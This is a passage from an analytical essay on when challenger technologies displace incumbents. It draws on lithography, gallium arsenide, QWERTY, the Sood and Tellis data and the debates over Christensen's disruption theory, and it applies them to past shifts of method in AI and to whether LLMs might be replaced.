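| **Large emergence challenge** | Little change for years, then rapid replacement ("illusion of resilience"): high-definition against standard television | Slowest replacement, if it happens at all ("robust resilience"): electric against gasoline cars before charging networks |

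In both cells of the bottom row, the incumbent looks equally safe at first. In the left-hand cell, the incumbent is not improving, and it keeps its market only until someone supplies what the challenger is missing. In the right-hand cell, the incumbent keeps improving during the wait, so the challenger may have lost its advantage by the time the missing piece is available.

Adner and Kapoor tested the framework on photolithography, the process that prints circuits on computer chips. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material called resist. The study covered ten attempts to replace one generation of these machines with another between 1972 and 2009. Some new generations took one to ten years to become dominant, and others never did. The two features of the ecosystem explained these differences well, while the quality of the new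 machine explained very little.

Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that one of the failed machines performed three or four times better than the old one, but an element its users needed wasn't ready. He compared it to having the best camera on the market but only poor film. In its published roadmaps, the industry gave new technologies three to five years to reach the mainstream. More often than not they took twice as long, and many never got there, even when companies and governments had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

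Ten cases from one industry is a small sample, and the thirty or so experts interviewed mostly knew how each contest had ended. Knowing that a technology failed makes it easier to judge that its ecosystem was unready. The framework would be more convincing if someone had classified the cases before the outcomes were known.

Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that every new technology in the study's sample already performed better than the incumbent when it was introduced, which makes them all upper attacks in Sood and Tellis's terms. The results therefore help explain how fast a better technology spreads and why an incumbent may survive it, but not how a worse technology becomes better. If anything, they are discouraging for a lower attack, because a weak challenger has to close the performance gap and may then face the same wait for its surrounding ecosystem to develop.

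### Limits that moved

Optical lithography is the best-known case of experts misjudging the limits of an established technology. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995), the economist Rebecca Henderson described how engineers repeatedly predicted its end and were wrong each time.

The standard formula for the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print is

smallest feature = k × λ / NA.

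Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k covers nearly everything else, including the resist, the mask and process control. With typical values from the late 1970s (a wavelength of 436 nanometers, an NA of 0.3 and a k of 0.8), the formula gives about 1.2 micrometers. Engineers saw some room for improvement, but many expected optical machines to reach their limit at around one micrometer or a little below.

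The obvious way to draw finer lines on chips was to stop using ordinary light. X-rays have a far shorter wavelength, and IBM in particular spent heavily on X-ray lithography. Electron beams can draw extremely fine lines directly on the wafer. Both technologies had major problems to solve before they could replace optical lithography. X-ray masks were very hard to make accurately, and an electron beam draws a pattern piece by piece, which is far too slow for mass production.

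Optical machines kept improving. Henderson traced the unexpected gains to better lenses, changes in what chipmakers needed and could do, and progress in complements such as the resist. The engineers had the physics right, but they treated parts of the formula as nearly fixed when other people's work could change them.

This continued long after her paper. Around 2003 the industry was preparing to move from light of 193 nanometers to 157, which required new lens materials. Developers instead put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the NA above 1, and the industry dropped the 157-nanometer project. The best of these "immersion" machines have an NA of 1.35 and work with a k of about 0.28, which gives features of about 40 nanometers, 29 times finer than those of the 1970s machine. The shorter wavelength contributed a factor of only 2.3, and the lens and k contributed the remaining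 factor of nearly 13.

Optical lithography did eventually get a successor, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV uses light of 13.5 nanometers, which glass absorbs, so the machine focuses it with mirrors in a vacuum. Researchers began the work in the 1980s, and chipmakers first used EUV in mass production around 2018 and 2019. Whether this counts as displacement depends on how one classifies EUV. It still projects light through an optical system to copy a mask, so one can call it the latest optical lithography. Its early developers called it soft X-ray lithography, and by that name a form of the X-ray challenger won after more than thirty years. Chipmakers also use EUV only for the finest layers of a chip and print most of the others with the older machines. Electron beams, another proposed successor, instead became a lasting complement to optical lithography because they are used to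 draw its masks.

Gallium arsenide was once a challenger to silicon as the material for computer chips. Electrons move about six times as easily in it as in silicon, and for much of the 1970s and 1980s many engineers expected it to replace silicon in fast computers. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray built the Cray-3 around it, but his company had delivered only one machine when it went bankrupt in 1995.

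Silicon was the worse material by the measure that Cray cared about, but it was better in most other respects that matter to a chipmaker. It is cheap and strong, so manufacturers can use large wafers. It also forms a stable insulating oxide on its surface, and it suits the low-power circuit design that the whole industry adopted. With so many customers, silicon also attracted far more research. If silicon chips improve by 40% a year, they make up a sixfold disadvantage in a little over five years, unless gallium arsenide improves too. (The real advantage of finished gallium arsenide chips was less than sixfold, so there was even less time.)

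A niche helps a challenger displace an incumbent only if the work done for the niche also improves the product for the main market. Gallium arsenide had the kind of niche that Christensen's mechanism requires, in lasers and mobile phone radio amplifiers, and it still sells there. But revenue from amplifiers funded better amplifiers and did little to solve the problems of putting millions of cheap transistors on one chip, so the niche didn't lead to the main market. In disk drives, by contrast, a maker that improved small drives for desktop computers was also improving what minicomputer makers would later want.

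### Lock-in

The incumbents discussed so far have held on because they were better for most uses, but an incumbent might also hold on merely because it came first. The economist Brian Arthur gave the standard theory of this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His starting point is that many technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, because producers learn from experience or users benefit from compatibility.

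In a small example in the style of his paper, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person picks A. That raises A to 10.1 and leaves B at 4, so the second person picks A too, and so does everyone after that. After a hundred adoptions, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 34 if the same hundred people had chosen it, but nobody has a reason to adopt B first.

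Arthur also considered users with different tastes who arrive in random order. Some prefer technology A and others prefer B, so at first each gains adopters by chance. But if A happens to get far enough ahead, its accumulated advantage outweighs the preference of users who like B, and from then on everyone chooses A. In this version, the chance order of early arrivals decides the winner, so nobody could have predicted it from the merits of the technologies.

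The QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), is the example that made the idea famous. Its designers arranged the letters in the 1870s, partly to stop the typebars of early typewriters from jamming. Typists learned the layout, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and new typists learned whatever the employers had. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a rival layout that was supposed to be much faster. Hardly anyone switched, although US Navy experiments in the 1940s, cited by David, indicated that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

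Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that nobody had shown QWERTY to be inferior. The Navy's experiments were poorly controlled, and Dvorak, who stood to gain from the result, was the Navy's expert on such studies at the time. A more careful government trial in 1956 retrained ten typists on the Dvorak keyboard. They needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, and afterwards improved more slowly than typists who had practiced on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that if a much better keyboard existed, its maker could have profited by paying for people's training.

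The criticism of the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard layout seems right, and it removes the best-known proof that markets get stuck with bad technology, but it does less to weaken the idea that early adoption protects an incumbent. Most operating systems now include Dvorak's layout for free, so users can switch without a new machine or an employer's permission, yet few do. This is what one would expect if the benefit is small and relearning takes substantial effort. Whether QWERTY is slightly worse or just as good, a challenger has to be better by enough to justify switching.

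The difficulty of switching technologies varies a lot, and estimating it is useful for forecasting. Someone who learned to type on QWERTY has to relearn a skill to switch, while someone who buys an LED bulb that fits the old socket only has to screw it in. AI chips designed around the transformer could help lock in today's architecture. Lock-in also weakens when users have to start over for some other reason. For example, when electronics makers turned to portable products, they had to design new circuits anyway.

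### Signs that an incumbent will hold

High sales and record performance are weak evidence that a technology will keep its position. The natural ice trade peaked well after the first ice-making plants opened, and steamships were already taking over routes when builders launched some of the finest sailing ships.

The sources of an incumbent's latest gains help show whether it will keep its position. In lithography, they came from lenses, resists and process control, which different groups were improving for different reasons, so the failure of one line of work didn't stop the rest. An incumbent is in a weaker position if it depends on increasing spending on a single method. Forecasters can test a predicted limit in a similar way, by listing the conditions it assumes and checking whether anyone is working to change them.

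If a stalled challenger already performs well and lacks only a complement, such as a better lithography resist or more charging stations, progress on that complement gives some warning of when the incumbent's stability will end. If the challenger's own performance has stopped improving, completing the ecosystem won't be enough for it to displace the incumbent.

A new technology can grow quickly while the established one loses little, if many customers use both. In *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James fitted a model of how one technology succeeds another to seven pairs of technologies across 105 countries. Earlier models generally assumed that people drop the old technology at the rate they adopt the new one, but this model estimates the two rates separately. It distinguishes switchers, who give up the old technology,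 from dual users, who keep both, and leapfroggers, who adopt the new one without ever having owned the old. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn established firms against underestimating their losses when switchers outnumber dual users. For LLMs, the corresponding question would be whether companies that buy another kind of model also cut their spending on LLMs.

The order in which an incumbent loses its uses can also help show whether it will be displaced. Steam replaced sail on short voyages first, then on longer ones as engines improved. A shipowner in 1875 who compared steam's routes with those it held in 1860 could have made a fair guess about which it would take next. Gallium arsenide also replaced silicon in some uses, but its gains stayed in radio and optics, where its particular properties mattered most. A challenger probably threatens the rest of the market if it keeps taking the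 next-hardest use, but probably not if it holds only a few specialized uses for decades.

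## How often displacement happens, and how the choice of cases changes the answer

Sailing ships, natural ice and disk drives have drawn a lot of attention partly because they make good stories. Few people write about weak challengers that never improved, so these cases can't show how often a weaker technology wins. A few researchers have tried to count the less memorable cases too. Their headline results seem discouraging for weak challengers, but the percentages measure several different things, and some are more encouraging.

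### One history, three frequencies

"How often do weaker technologies win?" can mean at least three things:

- the share of displacements in which the winner began weaker
- the share of weaker challengers that go on to win
- the chance that an incumbent loses its place within a given time, such as ten years

The share of displacements won by initially weaker challengers can be much higher than a weaker challenger's chance of winning. Suppose 100 challengers begin weaker than the incumbent and 10 of them win, while four begin stronger and two of them win. Weaker challengers then account for 10 of the 12 displacements, or 83%, even though only 10% of them win, compared with 50% of the stronger ones.

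Most of the challengers in the 12 displacements began weaker, but so did 98% of the challengers that lost, so a weak start is not a good sign. Someone who studied only the displacements could miss this, because they would leave out the challengers that lost. Choosing cases because the challenger won is called selection on the outcome.

The estimated chance that an incumbent is displaced also depends on how many markets the history covers and over how many years. If the 12 displacements happened in 20 markets over 50 years, a given incumbent had about an 11% chance of being displaced in any decade. If they happened in only five markets over the same period, the chance was about 38%.

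Famous precedents mostly show what share of winners began weaker. But an investor choosing a rival to LLMs needs to know what share of weak challengers win, and someone asking whether LLMs will last needs to know how likely an incumbent is to be displaced.

### Every technology in seven markets

Sood and Tellis, who introduced the terms "lower attack" and "upper attack", avoided choosing cases by outcome. They included every technology ever sold in seven markets, even those that never left a niche. They followed these 36 technologies for an average of about 50 years, using trade journals, company records and museum collections. They dated each technology's entry from its first commercial product and measured its performance each year by the best product that used it.

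| Market | Technologies | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | 9 | Megabytes per square inch |
| Display monitors | 6 | Pixels per square inch |
| Computer printers | 5 | Dots per square inch |
| Electric lighting | 5 | Lumens per watt |
| Music recording | 5 | Megabytes per square inch |
| Painkillers | 3 | Number of patients treated for one to benefit |
| Data transfer | 3 | Bits per second |

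They then turned the popular theory of disruption into seven hypotheses. Only the last of them held up:

| Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|
| Newcomers make most lower attacks | Newcomers made 47% |
| Established firms make most upper attacks | Established firms made 42% |
| Lower attacks start out cheaper than the incumbent | 12% did |
| Newcomers are more likely than established firms to cause displacement | Less likely |
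| A lower attack is more likely to displace the leading firm | Less likely, according to the statistical model |
| Small firms are more likely to cause displacement (or less, in a rival version) | No clear effect |
| A low starting price makes displacement more likely | Supported |

The first three findings are simple counts. The others come from a hazard model, which estimates the chance of displacement in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. In simplified form, the equation is

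ln(hazard) = baseline + b₁(newcomer) + b₂(lower attack) + b₃(small firm) + b₄(low price) + b₅(order of entry) + b₆(latest improvement) + λ.

The baseline changes with the number of years since entry, and λ stands for unmeasured differences between technologies. Sood and Tellis fitted separate equations for displacement in performance and displacement among firms. They left the lower-attack term out of the performance equation because a lower attack is defined by performance, so including it would be circular.

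The equation gives the logarithm of the hazard, so each coefficient corresponds to a percentage change in the hazard. In the equation for firms, a low price has a coefficient of 0.35, which raises the yearly hazard by about 40%. A lower attack has a coefficient of −2.6, which reduces the hazard by about 93%.

The researchers tested the model by removing one technology at a time, refitting the equations to the other 35 and predicting the outcome for the missing one. Using information available at entry, the model correctly identified 75% of the technologies that passed the incumbent in performance and 63% of those that didn't. For displacement among firms, the figures were 63% and 71%. Because only eight of the 36 technologies led to displacement among firms, most of the model's predictions of it were false alarms. It predicted 13 cases, and five were right. That is still a better rate than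 predicting displacement for all 36, which would have been right eight times.

### What the 8% leaves out

The study's best-known result is that newcomers making a lower attack caused only 8% of displacements in performance and 25% among firms. Both figures exclude lower attacks by established firms, which made up more than half of all lower attacks. Those cases matter here because a weak approach that displaced LLMs would be a new paradigm whether a startup or Google brought it to market.

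The paper's percentages are precise enough to recover the approximate counts for everyone:

| | Technologies | Passed the incumbent in performance | Displaced the leading firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower attacks | 17 | 6 (35%) | 5 (29%) |
| Upper attacks | 19 | 14 (74%) | 3 (16%) |
| All | 36 | 20 (56%) | 8 (22%) |

About a third of the technologies that began weaker eventually passed the incumbent. That is hardly rare for something that starts out worse, although Sood and Tellis conclude that disruptive technologies "rarely disrupt". The winner began weaker in 6 of 20 displacements in performance (30%) and in 5 of 8 displacements among firms (63%).

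These counts are hard to reconcile with the hazard model, in which a lower attack greatly reduces the chance of displacing the leading firm. Lower attacks displaced the leader almost twice as often as upper attacks. Controlling for other variables can reverse a simple comparison, but eight displacements are very few for an equation with six explanatory variables. The study therefore doesn't seem to show whether a weak start helps or hurts among firms.

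The paper gives enough data to set rough bounds on an incumbent's risk of being overtaken. Its seven market histories range from 53 to 127 years, so together they cover between 445 and 815 years. There were 24 crossings in that time, including four in which the lead changed hands again, so an incumbent lost its lead in performance about once every 19 to 34 years. Only six technologies started out worse than the incumbent and later passed it, or one every 74 to 136 years, which gives an incumbent a 7% to 13% chance per decade of losing its lead this way. Overtaking of either kind may be getting more common. Of the 18 technologies introduced before 1960, 8 passed the incumbent, compared with 12 of the 18 introduced later, although the later ones had less time.

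Christensen claimed that a challenger can win by becoming good enough for most customers while still behind the incumbent. None of the 36 technologies in the study did this; all eight that displaced the leading firm had passed the incumbent in performance. New technologies almost always brought some new advantage, but competition for mainstream customers continued on the primary dimension. The study didn't test changes within a technology, though, such as Christensen's smaller disks.

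A technology that overtook the incumbent did not always stay ahead. In lighting, gas-discharge lamps stopped improving for many years, and arc-discharge lamps overtook them. After almost twenty years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. An earlier study by the same researchers covered 14 technologies in four markets. According to its abstract, as reproduced on the blog Resource Connection, performance stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply, and the paths of rival technologies could cross several times or never. Which technology counts as the winner can therefore depend on the date chosen. Overtaken technologies also often survived, as dot-matrix printers did alongside laser and inkjet printers.

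### Christensen's own cases

Christensen objected to statistical tests of his theory because he thought their measures were too blunt, and recommended looking closely at individual cases. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh did so in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They took the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books on disruption and asked roughly 80 experts, mostly academics and authors of industry histories, whether each example had the features the theory describes. They didn't mention disruption until the end of each interview. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favored the theory.

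Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) gives the number of cases with each feature:

| Feature | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvement overshot what customers needed | 17 |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 |

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four features. If the features were unrelated, we would expect four or five such cases, so they occur together hardly more often than by chance.

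The cases gave the least support to overshoot, the idea that established products improve beyond what customers need. Studios replaced hand-drawn animation because it was expensive, and users of local computer networks kept finding uses for the extra speed. An expert on surgery, which keyhole methods had supposedly disrupted, asked what overshoot would mean in that field: "too little risk of death?" In other cases, established firms could not have responded. American law schools, for instance, would have lost their accreditation if they had taught too many hours online.

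The 9% is the share of the theory's chosen examples that fit the whole theory, not the success rate of disruptive challengers or any of the three frequencies. The share of cases in which established firms lost substantial market share, 48 cases or 62%, comes closer. But Christensen and his co-author picked the cases as examples of disruption, and King (2017) points out in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that such a sample favors the theory. A representative sample would presumably give a lower figure.

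The journal later published responses by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. The first objection doesn't help the theory much, because requiring more elements could only reduce the number of cases that fit all of them. The second is stronger, because with roughly one expert per case, the rule for settling disagreements seldom applied, and many results depend on one person's view of events that happened decades ago.

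King and Baatartogtokh also suggest why newcomers so often seem to win. In at least 30% of the cases, a change such as highway construction or the spread of the internet set off a rush of new businesses. Established firms joined in and often chose well, but newcomers outnumbered them, so most of the winners were newcomers even though most newcomers failed. The same can happen with technologies when weak challengers greatly outnumber incumbents.

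### Lepore and her critics

The year before, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore had attacked the theory in *The New Yorker*. According to Poynter (2014), she accepted that it explains some business failures but objected to building a general theory on a few handpicked cases. Slate (2014) reports that she re-examined Christensen's four main industries (disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel) and found facts that didn't fit. Seagate, his model example of a disrupted company, was still a leader in disk drives. U.S. Steel, supposedly disrupted by small mills that melt scrap, was still the country's largest steelmaker.

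She also criticized how Christensen defined success in disk drives. He counted a firm as successful if its revenue reached $50 million in any one year between 1977 and 1989, even if it collapsed soon afterwards.

Michael Raynor, who helped develop the theory as Christensen's co-author, defended it in *Of waves and ripples*. He replied that any definition of business success is arbitrary because every firm fails eventually, and that Lepore hadn't shown that a different threshold would change the results. On steel, he compared U.S. Steel with Nucor, the most successful of the small-mill companies. U.S. Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion in 1966, and Nucor had $21 million. By 1981 U.S. Steel had $13.9 billion and Nucor $545 million, and by 2012 they had $19.3 billion and $19.4 billion. Someone counting displacements by revenue would have recorded a clear win for the established firm in 1981 and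 a tie in 2012.

Lepore's counterexamples are open to the same complaint she made about Christensen's cases. Slate's Will Oremus, quoted in EdSurge (2014), wrote that her cherry-picked cases no more refute the theory than Christensen's prove it. Raynor similarly argues that case studies can show that a path to success exists and why it works, but that a claim about probability needs a test on a whole population. Christensen continued to think that critics had the theory wrong, and Christensen et al. (2018) say that people still widely misunderstand its core concepts.

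Raynor's prediction is narrower than most popular accounts of it: a newcomer is more likely to succeed if it starts in a market that established firms care little about than if it attacks them directly with a better product. The counts from Sood and Tellis slightly support this. Two of the eight newcomers that made a lower attack displaced the leading firm, compared with one of the eleven that made an upper attack. But a single different outcome could erase the difference, and a lower attack only roughly matches the path Raynor describes.

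### Choices that change the frequency

The estimate that a third of weak challengers win depends on several choices, beginning with which technologies count as challengers. Sood and Tellis include incandescent lighting among their 17 weak challengers, although it was the first technology in its market and had no electric incumbent. Leaving it out raises the success rate from 6 in 17 to 6 in 16. If the 17 included the first technology in each of the seven markets, leaving out all seven would raise the rate to 6 in 10.

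The study's entry rule moves the rate the other way, because it counts only technologies that reached the market and misses ideas that never left the laboratory. If developers abandoned two weak technologies for each one they brought to market, the true rate would be 6 in 51, or 12%. The choice of rule matters even more in AI, where a researcher can publish a new architecture without selling anything. The success rate would be near zero if every published proposal counted, but including only approaches that had raised a billion dollars would leave out nearly all the early failures.

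Whether a challenger counts as initially weaker also depends on when we date its entry. EUV lithography began weaker and later won if we start from the laboratory work of the 1980s, but it was an upper attack (stronger than the incumbent at entry) if we start from its commercial use.

The answer also depends on how performance is measured. Christensen's smaller disk drives began weaker because each drive held less. Sood and Tellis measure computer memory in megabytes per square inch, and on that measure a drive isn't worse just because its disk is smaller. They also reanalyzed printers using resolution per dollar. On that measure, four of the five technologies made lower attacks, and there was one displacement, when inkjet passed dot-matrix in 1987. A challenger to LLMs could give worse answers but offer better quality per dollar, so two forecasters could disagree about whether it was weaker.

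Some older research doesn't list failures at all. In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) reviewed the evidence that established firms rarely produce radical innovations and found that most of it came from studies of single products. The few studies of several products used whatever cases were convenient. Their own larger sample suggested that this view of established firms is not always valid.

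Past technologies may also be a poor guide to AI because AI attracts so much money and companies can copy a useful method in months. None of the seven markets that Sood and Tellis studied is a software market, and they include painkillers and music recording. But heavy funding doesn't clearly favor either side, since it pays for improvements to the incumbent as well as for challengers. It can also reduce the share of challengers that win while increasing the share of incumbents that are displaced. For example, if funding raises the number of independent challengers from 10 to 50 and lowers each one's chance of winning from 10% to 4%, the incumbent's chance of losing to at least one of them rises from 65% to 87%.

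### Reasoning from mechanisms

Because there are so few cases and so many defensible ways to count them, some forecasters prefer to ask how a particular challenger could win. This approach uses facts about the case that a frequency ignores. According to Raynor, a promising challenger starts in a market that the leaders don't value and depends on an underlying technology that keeps improving. Personal computers met both conditions, since they started with consumers and benefited from steadily better chips. Forecasters can check these conditions in advance, but a challenger that meets them can still fail. Raynor says AltaVista, Lycos and several other failed search engines were on the same path.

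Raynor tested whether the mechanism helps people predict which new businesses will succeed, using a set launched by Intel. Business students and executives who used the theory improved their accuracy by up to 50%. The significance of that gain depends on their starting accuracy, since a 50% improvement would raise a 10% hit rate to only 15%. The test was also limited to one company's businesses.

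Public predictions based on the mechanism have also been wrong. In 1995 Bower and Christensen warned that makers of 2.5-inch disk drives who ignored the new 1.8-inch format would lose their place to newcomers. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals, disagreed, and they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. King and Baatartogtokh report that manufacturers later stopped making 1.8-inch drives, while the 2.5-inch format became one of the two that dominate the industry. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging, but radiation imaging improved and ultrasound stayed in specialized uses such as prenatal care. Christensen also expected the iPhone to fail, but according to King, he later said that it was disruptive after all, to personal computers rather than to other phones. Because the mechanism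 can be reinterpreted after the event, it needs some outside check.

A forecaster can estimate the probability of displacement by starting from how often it has happened and then adjusting for the mechanism. In an invented example, 80% of winning challengers and 40% of losing ones were improving faster than the incumbent in their early years, so seeing a challenger improve faster doubles its odds of success. A forecaster who started from one in three would then give the challenger a 50% chance, while one who started from 10% would give it 18%. Both make the same adjustment for the mechanism, but their estimates differ widely because they started from different lists of past cases.

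## Whether past changes of method in AI fit the pattern

AI researchers have changed their leading method several times, and these changes are closer precedents for the possible displacement of LLMs than anything in the history of lamps or disk drives. In most of the famous cases, the winning method began weaker. How much weaker, and for how long, depends a lot on the test used and the starting date chosen.

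### Neural networks, expert systems and kernel methods

Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network with one layer of adjustable weights, in the late 1950s. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks have strict limits. The textbook example is "exclusive or", which is 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A single unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. The threshold must be at least 0 for the unit to output 0 when both inputs are 0, and w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ for it to output 1 when only one input is 1. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

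A second layer solves this problem, but no way to train one was widely known until 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error.

By the mid-1980s, the leading approach in AI was the expert system, a program that reasons with rules taken from human specialists. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion a year by 1985. The programs were unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered, couldn't learn, and cost a lot to maintain. Interest collapsed in the late 1980s, though rule processing survived as a feature of ordinary software such as Oracle's databases. Neural networks had little to do with the decline of expert systems. Many researchers turned next to case-based reasoning, which adapts the solution of an old problem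 to a new one. It dominated the main American AI conference in 1990, according to Senator, and then faded too.

In computer vision, neural networks eventually displaced kernel methods, above all the support vector machine of Cortes and Vapnik (1995). A support vector machine measures how similar a new example is to stored training examples, and it separates two categories with the widest possible margin. Its training has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. Kernel methods also worked well with a few thousand examples if people first designed good features for them, such as counts of the edges in each part of a picture.

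Neural networks were hardly weaker than rival methods at recognizing handwritten digits. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues reported a 0.7% error rate for their best convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. A support vector machine reached 0.56% in 2002, and a convolutional network reached 0.4% in 2003. Banks used LeCun's networks to read checks. Neural networks did worse on photographs of objects, mostly because they had too little training data. A standard collection of the 2000s had about a hundred categories, and researchers usually trained on no more than thirty pictures of each.

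ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs, appeared in 2009. Its yearly contest used 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories, and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among a program's top five guesses. Systems built on hand-designed features won in 2010 with a 28.2% error rate and in 2011 with 25.8%. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights, trained for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within two years nearly every entrant used convolutional networks.

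Neural networks took 43 years to prevail if we count from Minsky and Papert's book, 23 from LeCun's first convolutional network in 1989, or three from the arrival of ImageNet. The case resembles what Adner and Kapoor call an illusion of resilience, in which the incumbent is safe only until someone supplies what the challenger is missing. Neural networks had lacked labeled pictures and fast, cheap chips. Neither came from the check-reading niche, and video gamers had paid for the chips.

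### Neural and phrase-based translation

The leading translation systems of the early 2010s were phrase-based. They used translated documents to estimate how often one phrase corresponds to another, then searched for a combination of likely translations that also read well in the target language. Engineers tuned the systems' many components separately. Neural translation replaced these components with one network trained to produce the translation directly.

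*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with learned gates that control what they remember. One LSTM converted an English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the other generated a French sentence from them. In the same month, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) argued that a fixed-length list of numbers was a bottleneck for long sentences. Its recurrent network kept separate numbers for each English word and used attention, later the transformer's central operation, to weight those numbers when producing each French word.

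Researchers compared such systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. These are scores on the English–French test from a 2014 contest:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One LSTM pair, normal word order | 26.17 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 28.45 |
| One LSTM pair, English words in reverse order | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
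| Five LSTM pairs combined | 34.81 |
| Phrase-based system, with LSTMs choosing among its suggestions | 36.5 |
| Best entry in the 2014 contest | 37.0 |
| Neural system with a fix for rare words (October 2014) | 37.5 |
| Google's neural system (2016), one model | 39.92 |

A single neural network scored 3 to 5 BLEU points below the phrase-based baseline and further below the best contest entry, so by this measure the challenger started out weaker. Much of the gap came from vocabulary, because Bahdanau and colleagues' network knew only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, it scored 36.15 and the baseline scored 35.63, although the baseline had learned from an extra 418 million words of text. Whether the challenger was weaker in September 2014 therefore depends on which sentences are compared.

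A month later, *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reported a method that tracks which source word each unknown word in the translation corresponds to. This system was the first neural one to beat the contest's best entry. It won by only half a BLEU point, which is less than the difference that the scoring method can make. Sutskever and colleagues note that the contest's best entry scores 35.8 or 37.0 depending on how one computes BLEU. The next year, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reported that attention added 5 points to the score of a recurrent translator from English to German.

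Human judges agreed with the scores. At the 2016 contest, neural systems were significantly better than phrase-based ones in eight of the nine language directions in which they were entered, according to *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017). Google, which had run a phrase-based system for years, began switching its public service to a neural one that autumn. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports roughly 60% fewer errors on several popular language pairs.

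The phrase-based method was still better at some things. In May 2016 it set the record for correcting grammar, which can be treated as translation from bad English to good (*Phrase-based Machine Translation is State-of-the-Art for Automatic Grammatical Error Correction*, 2016). *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages* (2017) found that it was still the best option for languages with little translated text, and that an ordinary neural system failed completely when trained on 70,000 words or word fragments. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) identified text from unfamiliar fields as another weakness of neural systems. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) described one that scored 61.5 on medical text like its training data but about 12 on average in other fields. On computing text, a phrase-based system beat it by 4.3 points. Neural translation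 had taken over the main market while it was still worse in these cases, much as steamships took the busiest routes while sailing ships kept the long ones.

Google switched to neural translation about two years after the first competitive results. But Bahdanau and colleagues cite an attempt at neural translation from 1997, and counting from then, the method took 17 years to become competitive.

Neural networks also entered translation as a component of the incumbent phrase-based systems. The 36.5 in the table comes from a phrase-based system that proposed up to a thousand translations of each sentence and used LSTMs to help rank them. In September 2014 this hybrid was better than either method alone. Someone could reasonably have predicted then that phrase-based systems would absorb neural networks, but two years later there was little reason to keep the phrase-based part.

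### Recurrent networks and transformers

The transformer displaced recurrent networks, but it did not start out weaker. In *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the large model scored 28.4 BLEU on English–German translation. The best earlier result, from several networks combined, was 26.36 and took more than three times as much computation to train. On English–French, the large model scored 41.8 against 41.29, with about a fiftieth of the computation. It was therefore an upper attack, meaning that it outperformed the existing technology from the start. A smaller version scored only 38.1 on English–French, below the 39.92 of Google's recurrent system.

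The transformer was also only partly new. Recurrent translation models had been using attention for almost three years, and the transformer kept attention and dropped the recurrence. This made training faster because a transformer can process all the words of a sentence at once during training. A recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next, which leaves most of a chip's thousands of processors idle.

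Attention also requires less computation than recurrence for short texts. With n tokens and d numbers representing each token, an attention layer needs on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd², a ratio of n/d. If d is 512, attention takes about a tenth as many operations for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-token document. Most current alternatives to the transformer are designed to avoid this weakness on long texts.

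Researchers improved recurrent networks by borrowing from the transformer. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that several of the transformer's inventors showed in 2018 that recurrent networks could outperform it if they adopted some of its other features, and that hybrids did better still. *Simplifying Neural Machine Translation with Addition-Subtraction Twin-Gated Recurrent Networks* (2018) reports a recurrent system that scored 38.59 on English–French, half a point above the small transformer but well below the large one. These results did not lead to wider use of recurrent networks, and virtually every system in the 2018 translation contest was a transformer.

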